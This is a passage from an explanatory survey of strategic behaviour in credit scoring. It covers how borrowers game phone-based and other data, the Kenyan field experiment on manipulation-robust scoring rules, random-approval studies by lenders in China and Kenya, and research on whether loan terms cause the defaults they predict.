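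Frankel and Kartik prove that the optimum always gives manipulable data less weight than the stable rule does. In this example, the optimum is only slightly better than the stable rule. But they also construct cases in which the stable rule is about as bad as ignoring the data and the optimum is almost perfect.

The lender has to commit to the lower weight, which is difficult. If it uses 0.59, re-estimating the weight from the latest data will give 0.74, and switching to that weight will cause more gaming. Competition makes restraint harder because rivals can use the data that one lender has kept informative. Frankel and Kartik give credit scoring as an example of a market that settles on the stable rule, and they suggest that government policy or collusion could make scoring more accurate.

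### When borrowers can see how much data a lender uses

*Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models a lender and a borrower who needs money for a project. High-type borrowers succeed more often than low-type ones. The lender chooses its data coverage, the probability that it sees the borrower's digital profile, and can increase it at no cost. The profile reveals the borrower's type unless the borrower has successfully disguised it. Borrowers choose how likely the disguise is to work, and a better chance costs more. Only low types try, because a high type has nothing to gain from looking like a low one.

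If borrowers can see the coverage, they manipulate their data more as it rises, because their profile is more likely to affect their interest rate. When faking is easy enough, the lender earns more by limiting coverage. In one of the paper's numerical examples, half the borrowers are high types, who succeed 95% of the time, and half are low types, who succeed 80% of the time. The lender's profit peaks at about 70% coverage. The model's formulas imply that low types disguise themselves successfully 52% of the time at that level and 67% of the time at full coverage.

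The lender gains very little from limiting how much data it uses. The same formulas give an expected profit of about 3.74 per 100 requested at the best coverage, 3.73 at full coverage and 3.62 with no data. If faking data cost borrowers about 40% more, the lender would use all the data.

If borrowers cannot see the lender's coverage, the lender cannot credibly promise to limit it. If borrowers believed the promise and faked less, the lender could profit by secretly collecting more. Borrowers foresee this, so there is always an equilibrium in which the lender uses everything and low types fake accordingly. If faking is easy enough, all the low types succeed and the profile becomes worthless. The lender therefore never earns more by hiding its coverage, and sometimes earns less.

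Rajan and Xiong draw several conclusions for regulators:

- **Disclosure** can help the lender, because it makes a promise to collect less data believable.
- **Limits on data** may change nothing if they are moderate, but very strict ones can hurt both sides. In the example, borrowers as a group do best at a coverage of about 16%. High types gain from data, while low types lose.
- **A right to withhold data** can help even people who share theirs. Some low types stop faking and hide among people who withhold data for privacy reasons. Those who share are then safer on average, and their interest rates fall. In the paper's example, every group of borrowers gains.

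The case for disclosure depends on what borrowers learn from it. In the model they learn how much data the lender uses, which does not make faking easier. A real disclosure rule might tell them which variables count, and so what to fake. Rajan and Xiong consider that wider coverage may make faking harder, since altering thousands of variables is harder than altering a few. The lender still limits how much data it uses if faking remains easy enough.

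Secrecy fails in the model because borrowers correctly guess what the lender is doing. Real borrowers may not, and the German furniture shop's customers probably did not, so secrecy may have protected its model for a while. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this lasts, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions. Loan ladders make the rules easier to infer, since borrowers see their limit change after each loan.

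The model has only one lender, so it cannot show whether competition would undo the lender's restraint. It also assumes that the interest rate does not affect whether a project succeeds, which rules out self-fulfilling predictions.

### Retraining in a simulated credit market

Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that keeps retraining while borrowers game its model. They used the same 18,357 credit records as Brown and colleagues, which come from the data-science site Kaggle. Of the people in them, 45% had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten variables, namely the share of their credit limits in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans. After each round of training, every applicant changed these variables according to

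x′ = x − εθ

This is the earlier formula with ε = 1/c. The sign is negative because the score now measures risk.

The researchers tried sensitivities (ε) of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, of which only the lowest met their theorem's condition. In practice, retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. In a version with two variables, retraining settled close to the performative optimum at a sensitivity of 25 and oscillated at 100. Borrowers respond strongly at these sensitivities. Each variable has a standard deviation of 1, so at a sensitivity of 100, a weight of just 0.01 shifts that variable by a full standard deviation for every borrower.

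Lenders could also include data from earlier rounds when they retrain. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* shows that this makes retraining settle in a wider range of problems.

The simulation leaves out the harm that arises when some borrowers can alter their data more easily than others. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so gaming changes all scores equally and can never put Ben ahead of Ana. Applicants also return to their original data in every round, in line with the paper's assumption that borrowers have no memory. The simulation's code, in the software package WhyNot, has an option that lets changes accumulate, but Perdomo and colleagues did not use it in the paper.

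### When the change is real

The simulation also makes the common assumption that changing one's data never affects repayment, which makes every response a form of gaming. But some responses make people better borrowers. Paying off a card and opening another one can both reduce the share of a borrower's credit limit in use, and the lender sees the same improvement, but only paying off the card leaves the borrower with less debt.

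Suppose Ana and Ben's numbers measured monthly savings instead of calls. At a weight of 1, Ana would save 7 and Ben 9. If savings themselves make people more likely to repay, Ben may now be the safer borrower, and ranking him above Ana would be right. Frankel and Kartik advise giving data more weight when manipulation is productive effort. They also show that if the lender wants to identify gaming ability itself, the optimal rule gives the data more weight than the stable rule does, at least when gaming ability is not negatively related to the natural action. This could matter in lending if the people who find it easiest to meet a lender's demands are also the best at repaying.

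A lender can use later repayments to look for faked savings. If people who show savings of 9 repay less often than people with savings of 9 did before scoring began, some of the new savings may be fake. The comparison is only suggestive, since an economic slowdown would also lower repayment rates.

### Estimating how borrowers respond

A lender needs to know borrowers' costs of altering their data to design a strategy-robust rule, and a wrong guess can be worse than having no model. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a simple linear model. One variable predicts the outcome with a true weight of 1, and everyone's cost of changing it is 0.25. A lender that thinks the cost is 1 will choose a weight of 0.59. Its squared error will be 2.1 above the unavoidable minimum, compared with 1 if it ignored the variable and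 0.62 if it knew the true cost. Because all borrowers change the variable by the same amount in this example, the lender could remove much of the added error by subtracting a constant once it saw the new records.

Bracale and colleagues propose estimating borrowers' costs of altering their data from records gathered before and after a lender starts using a model. Their method looks for the cost function that best explains how the records changed. Data from only a few models cannot identify every possible cost function, because each model produces just one change from any starting point. The researchers therefore restrict the search to a broad family of functions that includes quadratic costs.

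They tested the method on the same Kaggle data, again with simulated responses. With 200 records from before and 200 from after, the cost estimates were close to the truth if the researchers correctly specified what borrowers gain from a better score. If they didn't, the estimates were biased, but the method still predicted well how people would change their records. The predictions were less accurate for models with larger weights than the one that produced the data, so a lender should be careful about relying on them when planning to raise a weight. The method also assumes that people with identical records have identical costs, which excludes some of the muddling that Frankel and Kartik describe.

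The simulated borrowers also behave exactly as the theory predicts. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that perfectly rational and informed people would produce abrupt jumps that often don't appear in real data. If the cut-off were six calls, for example, everyone who naturally makes between four and six would move to just above six, leaving a gap below it. Borrowers who must guess what an app rewards are unlikely to be so precise. Researchers in Kenya paid people to change their phone habits to learn how hard it is for them to do so.

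## A field experiment in Kenya that paid people to change their phone data

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) paid participants in Nairobi to use their phones differently, to measure how hard people find it to alter their data. They used these measurements to build scoring rules, then tested the rules on participants who could earn money by gaming them. They know of no earlier real-world test of this kind. They report further checks, and several things that went wrong, in an online appendix (2026).

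### An app that worked like a lender's

The researchers ran the study with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. Participants were adults who owned a smartphone and could travel to the centre. Staff found them in markets and other public places and through lists from earlier experiments. The team planned to enrol roughly 1,200 people, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trials in advance, but a larger budget let it enrol 1,557.

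Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which ran in the background and recorded calls, texts, app use, location, battery level and Wi-Fi connections. The researchers turned these records into more than 1,000 indicators, much as a lender would. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid people by mobile money instead.

Every Wednesday the app offered a new challenge, which ran until the following Tuesday. There were three kinds:

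- **Control challenges** paid a fixed sum however people used their phones.
- **Simple challenges** paid a rate for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The rate varied at random, and some people lost money for each action.
- **Complex challenges** paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that a person belonged to some group, such as high earners. The app guessed by applying a scoring rule to that week's phone data.

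The researchers used control and simple challenges in the first 19 weeks to measure how people responded to payment. In the last eight weeks, from November 2019 to January 2020, they used complex challenges to test the scoring rules. They independently randomized whether the rule was an ordinary one, fitted as if nobody would react, or a strategy-robust one, and whether it was secret or disclosed. Participants with a secret rule saw only the goal and the maximum reward, while those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to work out what different phone use would earn.

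### From payments to costs

The researchers took the earlier formula x′ = x + w/c and added a number γ for each person's gaming ability:

x′ = x + γw/c

Here x is the person's natural behaviour, w is the payment per unit and c is the cost of changing that behaviour. The estimation had four steps:

1. The researchers estimated each person's natural behaviour from control weeks, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given week.
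2. They compared this with what people did when paid. Since chance set the rate, people on higher rates differed from the others only in what they stood to earn. If one shilling per text leads to 29 extra texts a week, the cost c is 1/29, or about 0.035.
3. They estimated how much gaming ability varies. People who described their technical skills as advanced found changes 9% easier. The researchers inferred the remaining variation from how far each person's response was above or below the prediction. Overall, someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th.
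4. They searched for the weights with the lowest expected squared error once people had responded to them. For each candidate set of weights, they shifted everyone's natural behaviour by γw/c, using random draws for the unexplained part of γ, and compared the resulting scores with people's actual characteristics.

The last step estimates the performative optimum, assuming the model of behaviour is right. The researchers checked two of the model's assumptions. Responses were roughly proportional to payment, as the formula implies, although people reacted less to penalties than to rewards. The formula also assumes that paying for one behaviour doesn't change others, but paying people for missed incoming calls also made them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call. Most such side effects were estimated too imprecisely to distinguish from zero, so the researchers set all of them to zero.

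### Which behaviours are easy to change

The estimated costs imply that the same payment would change some behaviours much more than others. The table shows how much someone with a gaming ability of 1 would change each behaviour in a week if paid one shilling per unit.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Change for one shilling per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
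| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Day-to-day variation in evening texts | 92.4 | 0.01 |

Texts are cheap to send and calls cost more. The number of calls a person receives is more than twice as hard to change as the number they make, because someone else has to ring. For texts the difference is tiny, possibly because people often reply to them.

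Björkegren and colleagues conclude that complex measures, such as how much a person's texting varies from day to day, are harder to change than simple counts. That fits the advice in Björkegren and Grissen's earlier study to prefer indicators that are hard to fake. But the indicators are measured in different units, and raising a measure of variation by one may take many texts. The largest estimated costs are in the millions or higher, which in practice means that the researchers found almost no response to the payments. Their method also pushes uncertain estimates towards a high cost. A high estimate may therefore mean that an indicator is hard to fake, or that participants did not understand what the app was asking for.

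Even the estimate for texts is rough. A direct comparison of paid and unpaid weeks gives 24.5 extra texts per shilling, with a standard error of 16.1.

### One rule, weight by weight

The income challenge shows how the costs change a rule. Both versions of the rule start from a fixed sum of about 300 shillings and add or subtract an amount for each action. The researchers limited every rule to three behaviours so that participants could read it on a small screen.

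| Behaviour in the week | Ordinary weight (shillings) | Strategy-robust weight (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10pm | 0 | −0.121 |

In the control weeks, people with higher incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. The ordinary rule uses this pattern unchanged. The strategy-robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, cuts the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, and replaces incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

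Under the earlier formula, someone who responds to a weight w changes the behaviour by γw/c, which raises the score by γw²/c. If γ is 1, gaming adds about 5.4 shillings to the score under the ordinary rule and 1.2 under the strategy-robust one. More than four fifths of the 5.4 comes from sending fewer texts. A person with twice the gaming ability gains twice as much, so the score partly reflects gaming ability, which is the muddling that Frankel and Kartik describe. Smaller weights on behaviours that are easy to change reduce it.

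These sums are small because the rule barely distinguishes between people. Ten extra calls earn about six shillings. Someone who sent and received no texts would need to make more than 1,100 calls in a week to earn the advertised 1,000 shillings under the ordinary rule.

### What disclosure did to accuracy

The researchers measured error as the gap between what a rule paid a person and what it would have paid based on the person's true characteristic. They summarized these gaps with the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large ones. The table pools all the complex challenges, whose targets included income, marital status and scores on Raven's matrices, a non-verbal intelligence test.

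| Condition | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody reacts | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Error in use, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Predicted error, rule disclosed | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Error in use, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure made the ordinary rules 23% less accurate, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The disclosed strategy-robust rules were 9.3% less accurate than the secret ordinary rules, with a standard error of 4.2 points. That comparison is the relevant one for a lender that now uses a secret ordinary rule and is considering both adopting a strategy-robust rule and disclosing it. Disclosure raised the strategy-robust rules' own error by about 11%.

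When the rules were disclosed, the strategy-robust ones had 11% lower error than the ordinary ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). With secret rules, the reduction was 2% (p = 0.089). In the income challenge alone, which had fewer than 100 observations for each disclosed rule, the difference between disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.495).

A lender that can keep its rule secret therefore gains little from the strategy-robust method. Secrecy worked in the experiment because people were bad at guessing the rule. When the rule was secret, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75% when participants could see it. In the income challenge, people with no information about the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, although these estimates were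 too imprecise to be sure of.

A lender's approval rules may be harder to keep secret outside an experiment, where borrowers have more than a week to guess them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in one day.

The estimated increase in error from disclosure also depends on which participants are included. Some people in the final stage had earlier received simple challenges for the same behaviours, so the researchers repeated the comparison without them. The ordinary rules then had an error of $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure appeared to reduce error. Excluding these people removed 189 of 1,344 weekly observations but raised the error under secrecy by more than a third, so a few cases may have a large influence. That error also has a standard error of $0.45. Under disclosure,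 the strategy-robust rules still had a lower error than the ordinary rules, at $4.11 against $4.68. The experiment therefore supports this advantage better than it supports any exact figure for the effect of disclosure.

### Why a penalty on large weights does not solve the problem

Statisticians often penalise large weights to make prediction rules more reliable. The ordinary rules in Kenya used a common version of this penalty called LASSO, which adds a multiple of the weights' total size to the prediction error and so drives some weights to zero. This protects against patterns that appear in a sample by chance, but it does not account for how people will respond once the rule is in use. LASSO therefore keeps the behaviours that predict best in the original data, even if they are easy to change.

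Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of two behaviours. The more predictive one has a true weight of 1.4, against 1 for the other, but takes one-eighth as much effort to change. As the penalty grows, LASSO drops the behaviour that is harder to change and keeps the one people will manipulate. In the income rule, two of the three behaviours LASSO chose were texts sent and texts received, the easiest to change in the study.

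A lender could instead exclude the behaviours that are easiest to change from its rule. The researchers simulated this with their estimated costs, allowing LASSO to choose only from the half of behaviours that were most costly to change. For income, the predicted error under disclosure fell from $3.88 to $3.60, almost as low as the $3.59 of the strategy-robust rule. For the intelligence test, the error rose very slightly. A ban may therefore capture much of the benefit, although it discards useful information. However, the simulation relies on uncertain cost estimates. One table in the online appendix defines a permitted variable as calls of at least 60 seconds, while another defines it as calls of at least an hour. If participants were paid for hour-long calls, the estimated cost is a poor guide to how easily they could make more one-minute calls.

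Retraining has different weaknesses. In another simulation, with invented numbers, half the people are ten times better at gaming the rule than the rest. The ordinary rule has a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people respond. When the rule is retrained on only the latest round of data, each version fits its training data well but fails in use, and the weights swing back and forth without settling. Retraining on all past data settles at an error of 7.2 in use, close to the strategy-robust rule's 6.9.

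With the costs estimated in Kenya, simulated retraining came close to the strategy-robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For the intelligence test, it eventually did worse than the original rule. The researchers based these results on their model of behaviour and never retrained a rule on live participants.

### What the experiment can say about lending

The average weekly payout was close to the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan, about $4.80. But it overstates the incentive to manipulate phone data, at least in the income challenge, where most of the money came from a fixed starting sum. When a real lender refuses everyone below a cut-off, a few calls can determine whether an applicant gets a loan. Participants also did not have to repay the money, which made a given sum more attractive than a loan of the same size, though a loan may give the borrower access to larger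 ones later.

The targets were characteristics such as income and test scores. Sending fewer texts does not raise a person's income, so almost any response to these rules was gaming. The experiment could not detect real improvements in borrowers or the effect of loan terms on repayment. It provides evidence about degradation through gaming but not about entrenchment. The researchers reply that the targets are realistic for aid programmes and advertisers, which also infer such characteristics from digital records.

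The rules also predicted weakly before anyone gamed them. Phone behaviour explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in the intelligence measure. For intelligence, the target was whether a person scored above the median, so paying everyone $5 would have produced an error of about $5, compared with an expected $4.97 under the ordinary rule. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to a small, fairly similar group of people observed for a short time. Björkegren and Grissen's default models did much better, so a lender may have more accuracy to lose to gaming.

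Participants had more help than ordinary borrowers would get. Staff walked them through the app and gave them a practice challenge, and the researchers rounded the weights because focus groups had struggled with decimals. Many participants had already spent weeks being paid for individual behaviours, which might have taught them what the app recorded. Ordinary borrowers would probably understand a disclosed rule less well, at least at first, so disclosing it would reduce its accuracy less. But they would also have longer to learn and could copy each other.

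The researchers also chose targets partly because the ordinary and strategy-robust rules for them differed enough to compare. They acknowledge that this favours targets sensitive to gaming. Some targets were measures of phone use itself, such as the number of texts a person had sent in the first week. The average gain from strategy-robust rules might be smaller for a randomly chosen target.

The researchers' model of behaviour predicted the error of disclosed strategy-robust rules well, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13, but greatly overstated the error of ordinary ones. They suggest that the method works by avoiding weights that are easy to game, which does not require precise estimates of what it costs people to change their behaviour. The method does need to allow realistically for differences in people's ability to game the rules. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences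 from the model, it ranked the disclosed rules no better than assuming that nobody would react. They had initially set the size of these differences partly so that the two kinds of rule would diverge in simulations. After checking the setting against early results, they kept it in all but one week.

The experiment also had technical faults. Server problems prevented some people from uploading data during two weeks and forced the researchers to discard a third week. A formula for gaming ability contained an error until the final week, but the researchers calculate that the median strategy-robust rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version.

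All the rules were linear and used at most three behaviours, far fewer than many lenders use. A more complicated model may be harder to game, as Rajan and Xiong suggest, but it may also have unnoticed weaknesses. The researchers expect that others can extend the approach to more complex rules and to borrowers who only partly know the rules.

### Using the method where people already game the score

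The experiment began with people who had not been scored through the app, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. A lender already using a model sees data that borrowers may have altered. Björkegren and colleagues give equations for this case. The lender must randomly vary the weight its model gives to every behaviour and observe how borrowers respond. It then jointly estimates how hard each behaviour is to change and how borrowers would behave naturally, subtracting the estimated gaming from what each person did. The researchers warn that this method depends more on having the right model of behaviour than estimation from unscored data does.

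Many borrowers also apply only once, so a lender cannot follow the same person under several rules. To simulate this, the researchers kept one randomly chosen paid week per participant and estimated the costs again. They repeated this with many random draws. On average, the results closely matched the full estimates, with a correlation of 0.9987. That figure may overstate the agreement, because a few very large costs can dominate such a correlation. The estimated effect of technical skill varied widely between draws.

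The researchers also tried a cheaper method, asking 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how much a typical Kenyan would change each behaviour for a given payment. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs of changing behaviour measured in the experiment. In simulations, rules based on the guesses still recovered most of the performance that the ordinary income rule lost when it was disclosed, but they made almost no difference for the intelligence test. One online worker pointed out that a person paid for each second of calling could ring a friend and leave the line open all day.

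## What lenders learn from random approvals and random loan terms

Nobody in the phone experiment in Kenya received a loan, so it could not be used to study refusals or loan terms. To study those, a lender has to approve people it would normally refuse or give similar people different terms, and a few lenders have done so.

### Why wrong refusals last

Selective labels make some of a lender's mistakes last much longer than others, because it sees repayment only for the people it approved.

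Suppose a lender needs 80% of borrowers to repay, and a new group of applicants would repay 85% of the time. The lender makes ten trial loans to the group and continues only if at least eight borrowers repay. By chance, seven or fewer will repay about 18% of the time. The lender then stops lending to the group, gets no more repayment data and never learns that it was wrong.

If a group truly repays only 75% of the time, ten trial loans are even more misleading, because there is about a 53% chance that eight or more will be repaid. But the lender then keeps lending, and after 100 loans the chance that the repayment rate still reaches 80% is about 15%. After 1,000 loans it is close to zero.

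A lender that tries out many groups therefore ends up too pessimistic on average, because most of its remaining mistakes are wrong refusals. It can't see this in its own accounts, because every group it still lends to repays well enough. Larger trials reduce wrong refusals only gradually. The lender would wrongly drop the good group 12% of the time with 50 trial loans and 7% of the time with 100.

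A lender can check whether its model wrongly refuses people by continuing to approve a few of them at random. Repayment of loans from other lenders is a less reliable check, because refused people often don't find an equivalent loan. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* reports a trial that used credit-scoring software to assign loans at random among 1,601 people in the Philippines. Access to a loan raised people's total borrowing, which suggests that those without access didn't fully replace it elsewhere. Random selection matters because staff would tend to pick the most promising applicants, who may not resemble the rest.

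### A Chinese lender that stopped screening

For *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction* (2019), Lu, Zhang and Li worked with a Chinese microloan company that normally approved about 40% of applicants. Its staff decided by hand, using information such as age, education, income and city. For three weeks in December 2017, the company instead approved a random 40% of applicants. The paper's introduction says that the company approved every applicant, but the description of the design gives the 40% figure. Either way, the company did not screen the 5,214 borrowers.

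Of these borrowers, 59% defaulted, 25% paid late but in full, and 15% paid every instalment on time. The company lost an average of 729 yuan (about $109) per loan. Among 5,450 loans that staff had approved in the usual way that September, 36% defaulted and the average profit was 75 yuan.

The staff were clearly screening out risky applicants. If the September and December applicants were similar, these figures imply that about three quarters of the people staff normally refused would have defaulted. The other quarter would have repaid, which the company would not normally have discovered.

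Lu and colleagues then measured how selective labels affect a model. They trained some models on the loans that staff had approved and others on two thirds of the random loans, then tested all of them on the remaining third. The table shows how much of the variation in repayment each model explained.

| Data used | Trained on staff-approved loans | Trained on random loans |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (such as income and education) | 4% | 12% |
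| Online shopping | 17% | 21% |
| Phone use and movement | 63% | 79% |

Training on approved loans made every model worse, but the phone model lost only a fifth of its explanatory power, while the conventional one lost more than two thirds. Lu and colleagues conclude that alternative data can make up for much of the bias in a lender's records. One likely reason is that staff had chosen borrowers by conventional traits, so approved borrowers were unusually alike in those traits but still varied in phone use. A lender that already approves people by phone data would lose that variety too, so it should not expect the same protection. The 79% is also unusually high for a repayment model, and it comes from people the company had not yet been scoring on phone use.

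The models also selected different people. The researchers ranked about 540 test borrowers who used the social network Weibo and assumed that the company approved the top 45%, or 243 people. The conventional model, trained on approved loans, and the fuller model, which used all the data and random loans, had only 142 selections in common. Among borrowers selected by only one model, 57% of the conventional model's selections owned a home, compared with 34% of the fuller model's. The fuller model's selections also had lower incomes and less education, and lived in poorer cities. At this company, then, the people wrongly refused were mainly poorer.

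Better evidence doesn't always widen access. *Profit vs. Equality*, the 2023 journal version of the Chinese study, found that smartphone data improved its measure of financial inclusion by 23%, but that online shopping data could make it worse. In *Profits and Social Impacts*, Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026) used random approvals by lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia to estimate what would happen if the lenders used machine learning to choose borrowers for profit. Two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin by 7 to 9 percentage points, but would have excluded more women and lower-income households. Choosing only within income bands, so that the mix of borrowers stayed about the same, would have roughly halved the gain.

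### A Kenyan lender that overruled its own model

Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, studied a lender in Kenya that The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, identifies as Tala. From April 2018, the lender's software approved a very small random share of the applications that its scoring model had rejected, without telling the applicants. The lender wanted to check the model and see whether it could safely lend more.

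The researchers compared 5,023 randomly approved people with 4,352 people whose rejections stood, matching the groups by credit score and application date. The approved people took an average of 4.5 loans over about five months. A typical loan was $36 for 27 days at 15% interest, or about 200% a year. Compared with the rejected people, their reported monthly income rose by 21% and they became 24% more likely to have work. Text messages on their phones showed larger payments, and they travelled to more cities.

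These gains are probably too large, because the study could follow only people who applied again, and borrowers must repay before they can reapply. The sample therefore leaves out defaulters, whom the loans are most likely to have hurt. The lender's app had collected data over more than one month from 42,186 randomly approved borrowers, but only 23,946 randomly approved borrowers ever applied again. At least 43% of the borrowers in the app data are thus missing from the sample, and the paper does not report how many of them had defaulted.

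The income figures also come from loan applications, where people have a reason to overstate what they earn. As a check, Chen and colleagues used data that the app collected every month, whether or not people reapplied. They again found larger payments and more travel, but these data cover only people who kept the app and don't include income. The paper reviews earlier studies of digital loans in Nigeria, Kenya and Malawi, which found that borrowers felt better or coped better with shocks, but found little effect on income or savings.

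Jung Koo Kang, one of the researchers, told The Star that the usual cut-offs may be too conservative in emerging markets. The study cannot settle this, because a loan can help a borrower and still lose the lender money. Judging the cut-off would require the default rate among all the randomly approved people, which the lender should know but the paper does not report. The researchers also say they could not measure the effect on customers whom the lender approved in the normal way, though Tala (2025) described the study as evidence that its loans had improved its Kenyan customers' finances.

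### Do harsh terms cause the default they predict?

Suppose a lender charges borrowers with bad scores higher prices, and they default more often. They may have been riskier from the start. The high price may have put off safer applicants and left the riskier ones. Or the price may have made borrowers less able or less willing to repay. The score helps cause the default it predicted only in this last case, as in the self-confirming model described earlier.

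Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these explanations in a trial with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. About 5,000 applied and 4,348 received loans. After approving them, the lender gave a random 41% an unexpected rate cut. It also promised a random 47% that they would keep their rate on any loan in the next year if they repaid on time.

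People who responded to the same letter but received different rates made the same choice to borrow, so a difference in their repayment shows the effect of the rate itself. Differences in repayment between people who responded to different letters but received the same rate show how the offered rate affects who borrows. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

| Measure of default | Average | Offer rate one point higher a month | Actual rate one point higher a month | Promise of cheap future loans |
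|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of debt overdue | 9% | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.9 |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −2.8 |
| Loan in collection | 12% | +0.7 | +0.1 | −2.5 |

The promise of a discount on future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, and a bigger discount reduced it more. The promise did not change what anyone owed on the current loan, so it must have worked by giving people a reason to repay. The evidence for the other effects is much weaker. The offer rate had no statistically significant effects, and for the actual rate only the effect on months in arrears came close to significance.

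The trial therefore gives only limited support to the idea that high rates cause the defaults they predict, though it doesn't rule it out. At the estimated effect, the average surprise discount of 3.5 points a month would cut the share of debt overdue by 1.75 points, or about a fifth, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish this from no effect. Karlan and Zinman also studied proven repayers, whereas first-time borrowers at this lender defaulted about twice as often as repeat ones. No rate in the trial was higher than the customer's normal one, so the trial measured the effect of lowering a high rate, not of raising the rate for a bad score.

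The strong effect of the promise suggests another way a score can be self-fulfilling. If a bad score lowers a borrower's chance of getting future loans, and the borrower knows this, the score may cause default even if the current loan is cheap.

### Loan size can work in both directions

Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied about 340,000 loans to 85,000 people from an African digital lender with a loan ladder. The study was not a randomised trial. New customers all applied for $10, and the lender gave it to those whose phone-based score was above a threshold. The rest could reapply for a smaller loan, usually $5. People just above and just below the threshold were nearly identical, so a sudden change in default rates there shows the effect of loan size. Carlson thinks applicants were unlikely to have manipulated their scores to pass the threshold, because the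 lender disclosed neither the score nor its inputs.

The larger first loan increased defaults on that loan but did not change the chance that a borrower would eventually default. A small first loan therefore makes people with bad scores look safer than a $10 loan would, which is the self-negating loop from the earlier loan example. A lender that retrained only on first loans would underestimate these borrowers' risk on larger loans.

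Repeat borrowers, by contrast, defaulted less on a loan when the lender changed its ladder and made that loan larger than it would otherwise have been. Carlson argues that the increase led them to expect still larger loans, which made this one worth repaying. For these borrowers, a low limit could push people towards default and so confirm a poor score. But a steeper ladder also led more borrowers to default eventually, so much of the improvement was a delay in default. About half of all borrowers eventually defaulted, although only 9% of loans did, and borrowers had repaid nothing on 76% of the defaulted loans.

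The studies of other kinds of credit that Carlson reviews also have mixed results. Lending an extra $1,000 raised default on American subprime car loans by 16%, while lending an extra $50 lowered default on payday loans by 17% to 33%. In a randomised trial in Malawi, Giné and others gave a lender a way to recognise past defaulters by fingerprint and refuse them later. The threat of refusal improved repayment only among the riskiest borrowers. This suggests that terms affect people with bad scores most, which would tend to exaggerate any self-fulfilling effect.

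A change in terms can also improve repayment among existing borrowers but still raise total default by attracting new ones. Chen and colleagues describe a project, also in Malawi, that taught people about the late fees on a digital loan. Repayment improved slightly, but the lesson made the loan more attractive, and the extra borrowing raised overall default risk.

### When a lender's records are enough

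Lenders already hold large records of scores and repayments, and learning from those would be cheaper than running a trial. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when this is possible. They train a second model to predict the outcome from both a person's data and the score they received. If this model captures the true effect of the score, the lender can use it to estimate what would have happened with a different score.

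This generally fails with an ordinary scoring model because people with the same data always get the same score. In the earlier loan example, the stable model would produce the same records whether the score had no effect and the groups' own risks were 75% and 25%, or the groups were identical and the score caused the whole difference. Lenders could not tell which explanation is right by collecting more records of this kind.

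Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a lender can recover the effect under three conditions:

- The score contains some randomness, so that similar people receive different scores. The lender can then learn about any score that those people had a chance of receiving.
- The scoring formula is more complicated than the natural relation between the data and default. Suppose that default naturally rises in a straight line with some indicator, but the score follows a curve. Any curve in the actual default rates must then come from the score. This works only if the lender is right about the straight line.
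- The score has steps, such as two interest rates with a cut-off between them. A jump in default at the cut-off is then the effect of the higher rate, much as in Carlson's study. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the lender must assume that the rate affects everyone equally.

They tested these conditions on American census data with simulated effects. When the score was an ordinary linear formula, adding it to the second model made predictions worse under a new scoring formula. When they added noise to the score, made it more complicated or rounded it, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new formula.

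All three methods require the lender to have saved each borrower's score, and few public datasets include these scores. The methods also assume that borrowers don't alter their data in response to the score, for example to game it, and that one person's score doesn't affect another's repayment. The second assumption could fail if borrowers lend each other money.

Refusals are even harder to study. A lender can't measure a jump in default at an approval cut-off, because nobody below it has a loan, so it has to lend to some of the people it would otherwise refuse.

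### What randomisation costs

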